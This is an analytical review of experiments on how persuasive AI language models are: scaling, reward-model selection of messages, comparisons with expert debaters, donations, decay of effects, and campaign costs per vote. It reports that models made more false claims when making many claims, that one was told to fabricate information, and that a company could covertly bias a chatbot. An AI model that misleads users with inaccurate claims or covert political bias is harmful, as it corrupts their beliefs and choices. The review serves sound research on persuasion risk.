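A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so the curve alone doesn't show that persuasion will soon stop improving. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted an "imminent ceiling" because the best models already had perfect scores on a three-point scale, and making them larger could not raise those scores. Each message got one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or less were estimated to persuade nobody, and impact rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer significantly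 predicted its impact. Neither did the length of its messages or their amount of moral or emotional language.

This plausibly explains the lower part of the curve, since a message that wanders off topic is unlikely to persuade anyone. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a test that all the best models pass can't distinguish a competent message from a brilliant one, so it could not detect whatever might make a future model more persuasive. The researchers also warned that they had not randomly assigned size or score, so a third factor could explain the pattern. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, the version published in the journal PNAS in 2025, calls the score only a "potential mediator" of the larger models' advantage.

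The fitted curve also conflicts with some direct comparisons. It implies that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by about 4.7 points, but Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Qwen1.5-7B may be unusually persuasive for its size, or returns may shrink even faster than the logarithm implies. More flexible curves did not fit significantly better.

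### Conversations

In a much larger experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3.6 points more.

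This time the researchers measured scale by the amount of computation used to train each model. Across all the models, before any were trained specifically to persuade, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points. The leading models of the time had an impact of about 10.6 points. If the 1.59-point trend held beyond them, a model trained with ten times their computation would have an impact of 12.2 points, and one trained with a hundred times would have an impact of 13.8.

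These slopes are smaller than the 2.9 points per tenfold increase in the earlier experiment, but the comparison is difficult because these measure the effect of more computation and the earlier one measured the effect of more parameters. The earlier experiment also included much smaller models, some of which could barely write a coherent message.

Among models that companies had trained for conversation, impact did not reliably rise with scale. The estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This estimate is very imprecise, but it was significantly lower than the gain among the uniformly trained models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an impact of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024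 version, which is probably the same size. By the overall trend, a gain of 3.5 points from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.5/1.59)).

### Why scale is not intelligence

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed in their post-training, the training developers add after a model has learned to predict text. A model's ability depends on its data and post-training as well as its scale. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that people rated each generation of its models, from Claude 1 to Claude 3, as more persuasive than the last, among both its small, fast models and its large ones.

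The logarithmic trend is therefore consistent with constant returns to intelligence. As in chess, each tenfold increase in computation may add about the same amount of ability. If so, each such gain in ability adds 1.59 points, and only the return to computation diminishes. To find out, researchers would need to measure reasoning separately and compare models with the same post-training.

Post-training can also make a model more persuasive without making it better at reasoning. A model trained on a vast range of writing can argue for a position in many ways, some much more effective than others. Ordinary training for conversation doesn't particularly favour the more effective ones.

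Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of correcting this in open models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first was training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the project. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The second used a reward model, a separate program that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to an average impact of 7.3.

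Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the 2025 preprint that the reward model raised the impact of the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. They concluded that people with limited computing resources might be able to build highly persuasive systems.

But the small model relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how far people changed their minds. The whole system was therefore neither small nor cheap to develop. Its most valuable part may have been the data on real people's reactions, which even a very intelligent persuader could not get by reasoning alone.

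A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write persuasively, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Finally, training the model to prefer more persuasive arguments to less persuasive ones added almost nothing.

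With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the final stage could have had a modest benefit that was too small for the experiment to detect. The conspiracy-trained model may also have started as a poor persuader, with more room to improve. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than a neutral text in this experiment, although GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive in 2024. The results may therefore depend heavily on the choice of issues and texts.

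### Choosing the best of many messages

The reward model searches through candidate messages for the best one, but its predictions are imperfect. Suppose that a persuader's predictions correlate at *r* with the messages' real effects, which follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If she picks the highest prediction out of *N*, her expected gain over a random message is

gain = *r* × σ × *e*

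where *e* is the expected highest value among *N* draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the 2024 experiment, individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, after allowing for the issue, the model and its size. The table uses this figure as an illustration.

| Candidates | *e* | Gain with perfect predictions (*r* = 1) | Gain with weak predictions (*r* = 0.3) |
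|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 13.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 16.8 points | 5.0 points |

Adding candidates brings diminishing returns, but doubling the accuracy of the predictions, from 0.3 to 0.6, would double the gain for any number of candidates. A persuader with weak predictions should therefore try to understand her audience better before she writes a million messages. Greater intelligence might help with that, but so would more data on how people have responded in the past.

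The gains in the table are probably overestimates for a good model. Some of the 720 messages came from weak models and made little sense, which widens the spread. The experiment also can't show whether a bell curve describes the best message in a million. Adding 16.8 points to the average impact of 5.8 would mean a 200-word text could move opinion by more than 22 points, well above any average the two experiments found for a whole conversation.

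The same formula gives a rough idea of why the reward model helped some systems more than others. If we treat each conversation as a single choice among 12 candidates (*e* ≈ 1.63), the open models' gain of 2.3 points implies that *r* × σ was about 1.4 points. In the project's third study, choosing among 20 candidates (*e* ≈ 1.87) added only 0.8 points for the companies' own models, so *r* × σ was about 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which would reduce σ and therefore the gain from choosing.

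### Personalisation

A persuader could also tailor the message to each listener. The researchers tested this by giving models a person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, sometimes with nine other details such as age and political party. They also trained some models on conversations that included this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an impact of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

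Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. That would limit how much even a perfect understanding of each listener could add. But even the models without the extra information could learn a good deal about someone during the conversation and adapt what they said. A more capable model might also make better use of the same details. The result shows that these models gained little from knowing more about people in advance, but not that a better understanding of each listener would add little.

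### More claims, and more false ones

Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. Telling the model just to be as persuasive as possible produced an average impact of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction. These were appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing.

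The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and professional fact-checkers verified a sample. The number of claims in a conversation, or claim density, was the best predictor of persuasive impact that they found. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in impact that the experimental conditions produced, and 75% among the companies' models. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims, so an instruction to use evidence may also have worked in other ways, for example by making the model sound more confident.

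Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when they made more claims. When told to concentrate on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones per conversation, compared with at most 8 true and 2 false. Using the reward model on the open models also reduced accuracy, by about 2 percentage points.

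The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiment, conditions with more false claims had no greater impact than others with the same total number of claims. A model may make false claims because it runs out of relevant facts it can state accurately and fills the remaining space with less reliable claims. This would fit the finding that larger models were more accurate when their post-training was the same. But GPT-4.5, one of the largest models, made false claims more than 30% of the time in one of the studies, about as often as the 8-billion-parameter model.

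To estimate the maximum combined effect of these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose conditions it predicted would be most persuasive. Their average impact was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were false instead of 16%. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points.

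A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

### Tests of newer models

Experiments published in 2026 have tested newer models, but the main ones compare models with each other and don't estimate how impact changes with scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans, covering the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude had also come first and Grok generally last among the models available in August.

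Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing the other models. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points between the August and November models. Google's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 points ahead. These changes are consistent with newer models persuading better, but each is within or close to its margin of error. The experiments are also harder to compare because the second asked models to argue only against people's existing views.

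Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their experiments can't separate the effect of capability from that of post-training. Grok 4 also fits their conclusion poorly. It was the least persuasive model overall in November, even though its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. This result is consistent with the 2025 finding that differences in the companies' post-training can outweigh differences in scale.

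The new results also complicate the evidence that making more factual claims persuades people. Chen's team used the same fact-based instruction as the 2025 experiment and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions shifted much more in conversations where the model suggested a practical step, such as signing a petition, though a model may be more likely to suggest this to someone who is already being persuaded. These findings don't refute the earlier result, because the study covered only two issues and rated how prominent evidence was on a five-point scale instead of counting claims.

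In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted claims and again found that claim density strongly predicted persuasive impact, for human persuaders as well as for AI. The study used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

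## AI against expert human persuaders

The experiments on model size mostly compare AI models with each other. To find out whether people are near the ceiling on persuasion, researchers have to compare the models with the best human persuaders they can recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this in four preregistered experiments, published in June 2026 and later revised. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

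In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. They didn't know which kind of partner they had. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, all instructed to concentrate on information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiment. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something other than politics.

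### Laypeople, canvassers and champions

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions.

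The debaters had a lot of help. They chose the ten issues by vote, picking those they expected to argue best, and earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. Each also held about five practice conversations. The best could win £1,000, and all could earn a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive impact (points) | AI's lead (points) |
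|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI | 6 models | 12.9 | – |

The last lead is slightly larger than the difference between 9.7 and 12.9 because it compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, which did a little better than average.

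Elite debaters beat random laypeople by 3.6 points, which reflects the combined effect of their skill, pay and preparation. AI beat the debaters by a larger margin. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, so their thousands of conversations gave them no visible advantage, though they had presumably learned to persuade by talking rather than typing.

AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can't move up more than 15 points.

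### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have learned from programs that beat them, and the researchers wanted to know whether debaters could do the same. They gave 43 debaters a tool for studying the AI during two four-hour sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

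The coaching led the debaters to write 19% longer messages and make 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their impact rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement may have been due to chance. Eight hours is also a short time to change habits they had built over an average of nine years of competition.

### How little individuals differed

Persuaders within each group had similar results. Pooling the groups, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation between individuals was 0.7 points after allowing for chance. Among the elite debaters before coaching, the estimate was zero. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated impact of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's in those experiments. In every group, the estimated chance that a new recruit would beat the AI was below 0.1%.

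These individual estimates are imprecise because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If listeners' responses to the same persuader had a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 18 conversations would have a standard error of about 3.5 points (15/√18), several times the estimated difference between persuaders. The statistical model reduces this noise by pulling each person's result towards the group average, which is why the best coached debater scored barely above the coached group's 9.7.

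In a second analysis without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every persuader had been as good as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly higher by chance. So it is very unlikely that many of these people could match the AI, but the analysis could have missed one or two exceptional persuaders.

The small spread could mean that skill matters little in a short text conversation, or that something such as writing speed held all the debaters back to a similar degree.

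### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in less than a second. The researchers suspected that this difference in throughput (text produced per unit of time) explained the AI's lead. To test this, they added a version of the AI that had to write like a debater.

Slowing it down was easy. Software held back each reply for a time drawn at random from a bell curve with its extremes cut off, averaging about 92 seconds. Shortening the replies was harder, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely, with some writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

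target = (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*)

where *E* is the average length they wanted (51 words), *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 57 words by the halfway point, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57)/0.5, or 45 words. In the end, the replies averaged about 55 words.

People were randomly assigned to talk to the slowed AI, the ordinary AI or a coached debater. The ordinary AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The slowed AI's lead over them was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI, so reducing the AI's throughput lowered its persuasiveness by more than the difference between a random layperson and an elite debater.

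Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that throughput caused the drop. They changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The restrictions may also have hurt the AI in ways unrelated to throughput. It was instructed to concentrate on information, a strategy that had proved effective in conversations with no length limit, and a different strategy might work better in 55 words. The debaters, by contrast, had spent hours getting used to writing short messages.

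### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets AI fit more facts into a conversation. Their software counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation for the ordinary AI and about 12 for the slowed version. They plotted the average impact of 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, against the logarithm of each group's average number of claims. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in impact between groups.

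Ratings from the people they talked to also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered two of its scores by about 11.8 points each: argument strength and how much people felt they had learned. Its scores for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and people rated it more humanlike.

But, as in the 2025 experiment, the researchers didn't randomise the number of claims, so the correlation is weak evidence that making more claims is what persuades people. Someone who writes five times as much has room for more claims, but also for more examples, more answers to objections and more explanation of why a fact matters. A better test would vary the number of facts in replies of the same length.

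The 89% is the share of the variation in groups' average impacts that claims explain, not the share of the variation in individual people's changes of mind. Averaging over about a thousand conversations removes most of the differences between listeners. If the group averages had a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual responses varied around them with a standard deviation of 15, even a perfect correlation between groups would explain only about 4% of the variation between individual conversations (9/234).

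The coached debaters are a problem for the explanation. The published increases imply that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, so the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with them. The ordinary AI made 37 claims to the slowed AI's 12, which is about 1.6 doublings, and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than 3 points, which is well outside the interval.

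Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar hint when they analysed individual conversations. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. When they included the slowed AI, though, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive for the same number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. The debaters may have chosen better facts, or made better use of the few they had.

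The accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely between models, so more claims did not always mean better information. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

### How much more a reader could take in

If AI's lead comes mainly from writing more, the time people have to read should limit it. The AI sent about 6.5 replies of 294 words in a conversation, or some 1,900 words. Hackenburg and colleagues don't estimate reading time, but at the average speed of 238 words a minute, these replies would take about 8 minutes to read. That is more than half of a 14-minute conversation, and the reader also needs time to think and type. A debater's replies would take only about a minute and a half to read.

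If the AI wrote twice as much, its text would take people 16 minutes to read, but the typical conversation lasts 14 minutes. People who spent all 14 minutes reading and never replied could read only about 1.75 times as many words as they did. If the number of claims rose in proportion and each doubling added 2.6 points, the AI would gain about 2 points. This is probably an overestimate, because the AI would have no replies to respond to, and the claims themselves may not cause the effect.

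Human persuaders were limited by how fast they could write, but with AI the limit is how fast people can read. People could skim, but they would miss some of the text, and longer conversations would require more patience. To persuade much better than today's AI in the same 14 minutes, a future AI would have to choose its words better, because people have little time to read more of them.

### Speed or better arguments

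Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, interprets the results as showing that AI is now better than people at persuasion by text. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls them "definitive", but notes that humans can match the AI if researchers artificially constrain it. His interpretation is fair if the question is who would win in an ordinary text chat, since an AI doesn't have to type slowly and a campaign that used one would benefit from its speed.

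The AI's lead disappeared, however, when it was slowed so that it had about as much time and space as a debater. This comparison comes closer to testing how much better reasoning would add with everything else equal, including time. Even at the top of the interval, better arguments would have added only 1.6 points, less than half of the AI's usual lead over coached debaters.

The AI's reasoning is still relevant. Writing 294 relevant words in under a second takes a great deal of knowledge, and a person who could type that fast might have nothing useful to add after the first 54. The slowed AI also fit more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters into messages of roughly the same length, though it was no more persuasive.

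The missing experiment would remove the humans' speed disadvantage. If debaters had an hour for each reply, or could draw on a library of prepared paragraphs, they might write 294 words as persuasive as the AI's, in which case the AI's lead would be almost entirely due to speed. The chat platform didn't allow this. To stop people passing off AI-generated text as their own, it disabled copying and pasting, and it didn't let the human persuaders type while they waited for an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers.

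An earlier comparison, which used an older model, suggests something similar. *This House Debates AI* tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five people judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. With only 100 debates, its true win rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower, and the judges were deciding who won, which isn't the same as changing their minds. Still, Llama showed no clear advantage over experienced debaters.

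### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations of real money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

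Compared with a control group, people gave 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The difference of 10.8 pence has a 95% interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. AI raised both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who did.

The paper's summary describes AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. AI would be about twice as effective if their true effect was 12 pence, and more than ten times as effective if it was 1 penny.

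Volume may explain less of AI's lead here. Earlier research had found that conversations dense with information did relatively little to get people to take political action, so the researchers instead told Claude to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. People rated it above the canvassers on this and on six other ways of encouraging donations that it had not been told to use. The largest gap was in one of those six, helping people plan how to give. But the researchers did not test a slowed version of Claude in this experiment, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its lead.

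Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beat the experts but thinks the paper substantially overstates the donation result. The canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about larger gifts. The money was also a bonus that people had only just received, and giving away 50 pence of it is a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly payment.

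### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back for another survey. The median time since the conversation was 10 months for the first two experiments, 5 months for the third and 4.5 months for the fourth.

AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The effects of human persuaders had also mostly faded. When people from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus, the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave.

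In the 2025 experiment, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have remained after five months, let alone ten. Most of the effect therefore seems to fade early while a small part lasts much longer, though this comparison mixes different studies and models. The follow-up was also not preregistered, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

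This fading limits AI's lead over time. A lead of 4 or 5 points straight after a conversation can't still be that large when AI's whole effect has fallen to 1.9 points, unless the people who talked to human persuaders have moved in the opposite direction. An AI could talk to the same people again, which would cost much less than sending a canvasser back. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

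### Beyond a paid text chat

Typing puts humans at an unusual disadvantage. Someone who speaks at 160 words a minute for half of a 14-minute conversation says about 1,100 words, three times as many as the debaters typed. People can only follow speech up to a certain speed, so a talking AI's advantage in word count would shrink from more than fivefold to at most 1.7-fold. If AI's lead over debaters came from producing more words, it should be much smaller in a spoken conversation.

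Human persuaders may also gain from being seen and heard, especially in a courtroom or negotiation, where their standing matters. The evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and another in which attentive listening over video did not make people more persuasive.

All the persuaders were strangers to their audience. A family doctor who recommends a vaccine already has the patient's trust, and the experiments didn't compare AI with anyone in that position. The experiments also had no one arguing the other side. In an election or a trial, people hear from both sides, and an opponent would answer some of the AI's 37 claims.

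Participants also earned about £12 an hour. They could stop after the second turn, but most stayed much longer. Few voters would spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's messages about the state pension age. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers persuasion the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is harder.

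## Election campaigns and the dispute over superhuman persuasion

A persuader who does well in an experiment might change very few votes in an election. A campaign can't pay every voter to read its messages for a quarter of an hour, so it has to get their attention. Its opponents also reply, and most voters already prefer one party.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers compare them with voters it did not contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing studies of American campaigns with nine new ones. The table gives the average gain in support for the campaign's side in the existing studies.

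| Type of election and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

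In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact persuaded about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman regard as practically zero. Talking to voters in person or by phone did little better, with an average effect of 0.58 percentage points (interval −0.50 to 1.66) when the new studies are included. Campaigns seemed to do better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, though only the estimate for ballot measures is clearly above zero.

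Kalla and Broockman think party loyalty explains most of this. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the main arguments in the news and remembered what matters to them. Few of them hold views that conflict with their party's, so one more leaflet or conversation gives them little reason to switch.

Rival campaigns cancelling each other out is an unlikely explanation, because these experiments compare voters within the same election, and an opponent can't reply only to the people whom researchers picked at random. Poor canvassing is also unlikely, because Working America, the organisation that ran the new experiments, had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral primary. In the summer of 2016 it raised support for a US Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day.

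Better analysis may help a campaign find the few voters who are still open to persuasion. In a short summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America used early experiments to identify such groups. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls and intuition. In the full paper, they warn that this kind of result could be a fluke. A more intelligent analyst might find such voters more often, but would still need data from early experiments, which require money and canvassers.

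Advertising also has small effects. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported that, across 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans, presidential campaign ads changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. In a field experiment with two million voters, published in 2023, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues tested an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump and found no effect on overall turnout.

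All of these results come from human campaigners using familiar methods. Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might develop more persuasive messages.

### AI conversations with voters

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that tested chatbots arguing for real candidates. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in the previous two presidential elections. A chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.

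*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, reports that each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, use facts and adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs and on national elections in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AIhub that the chatbots persuade people by making many factual claims, which aren't necessarily accurate.

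These results conflict less with the field experiments than they seem to. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a 100-point scale will still vote for Trump. Human campaigners can also change minds a few months before an election, but the change usually fades. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained weeks later, which would be 1.3 of the 3.9 points. Nature Asia also cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics, because the participants had agreed to talk with an AI that they knew would try to persuade them.

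The two chatbots were presumably about equally good at reasoning, yet one had more than twice the effect of the other. The difference probably came from the candidates, their supporters or the facts the models had about each side, and a more intelligent persuader would still have to argue for the same candidate.

### What a vote costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of winning a vote with AI, including the cost of getting someone to talk to it. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds worked at least as well as a newer chatbot. This conflicts with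 the fourfold advantage in Lin's experiment, perhaps because Chen and colleagues tested opinions on policies and Lin's team tested opinions on candidates.

Chen's team then recruited people to talk to a chatbot in three ways. They estimated the cost per vote by dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05, assuming that 5 in every 100 conversations would win a vote.

| Method of recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
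|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated that video ads on YouTube cost $100 per vote, at about 5 cents per view. They assumed that an ad would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, because people pay less attention outside an experiment. An experimental effect of five percentage points would therefore shrink to 0.05 points, or one vote per 2,000 views, which would cost about $100.

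These assumptions strongly favour AI. The figure of 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted, and the median guess was 14%. At 14%, the same ads would cost about $7 per vote. The estimates for AI also assume that a chatbot loses none of its effect outside the experiment, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be too generous. If it lost half its effect, each vote would cost between $96 and $147.

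It is also hard to persuade many people this way. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win only about 5,500 votes.

Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money was spent on getting people's attention. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per vote, but it wouldn't get more people to start a conversation unless it also wrote better ads.

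Someone who controlled a popular chatbot would already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. They also cite reports that campaigns use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. A company could bias its chatbot without buying ads, but it would risk losing users if journalists or rivals noticed.

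### The case against superhuman persuasion

Some writers expect a superintelligent AI to persuade people far better than any human can. Sceptics reply that extraordinary persuasive talent is hard to find even among humans. A chess champion beats almost everyone, year after year, whereas famous politicians typically rise to power once or twice, in a country and at a time that suited them. There are no good examples of anyone repeating this in very different political systems. Sceptics also argue that, beyond a fairly modest level of skill, success in sales depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

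The lack of repeated success is weak evidence that brilliance helps little, because a political career leaves time for few attempts. As with chief executives, most leaders could be ordinary even if brilliance greatly improved a politician's chances, because brilliant politicians are rare.

Slow and noisy feedback is a better reason to expect limits. Chess players learn the result of every game within hours, but a campaign gets one result every few years and can't easily tell which of its messages mattered. This makes it hard for a persuader to learn, however intelligent it is. AI developers can partly address this by measuring opinions straight after a conversation, which is how researchers trained the reward model in the 2025 experiment, but data on votes or lasting loyalty are much scarcer.

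People also resist persuasion and learn from experience. A trick that works on one voter may fail on the next if the first voter has warned the second, and many internet users now ignore messages that look AI-written. Some sceptics also argue that humans may be closer to the ceiling on persuasion than on mathematics, because our ancestors' success depended partly on persuading one another but not on proving theorems. But evolution could not have prepared people for a persuader that talks to millions of them at once.

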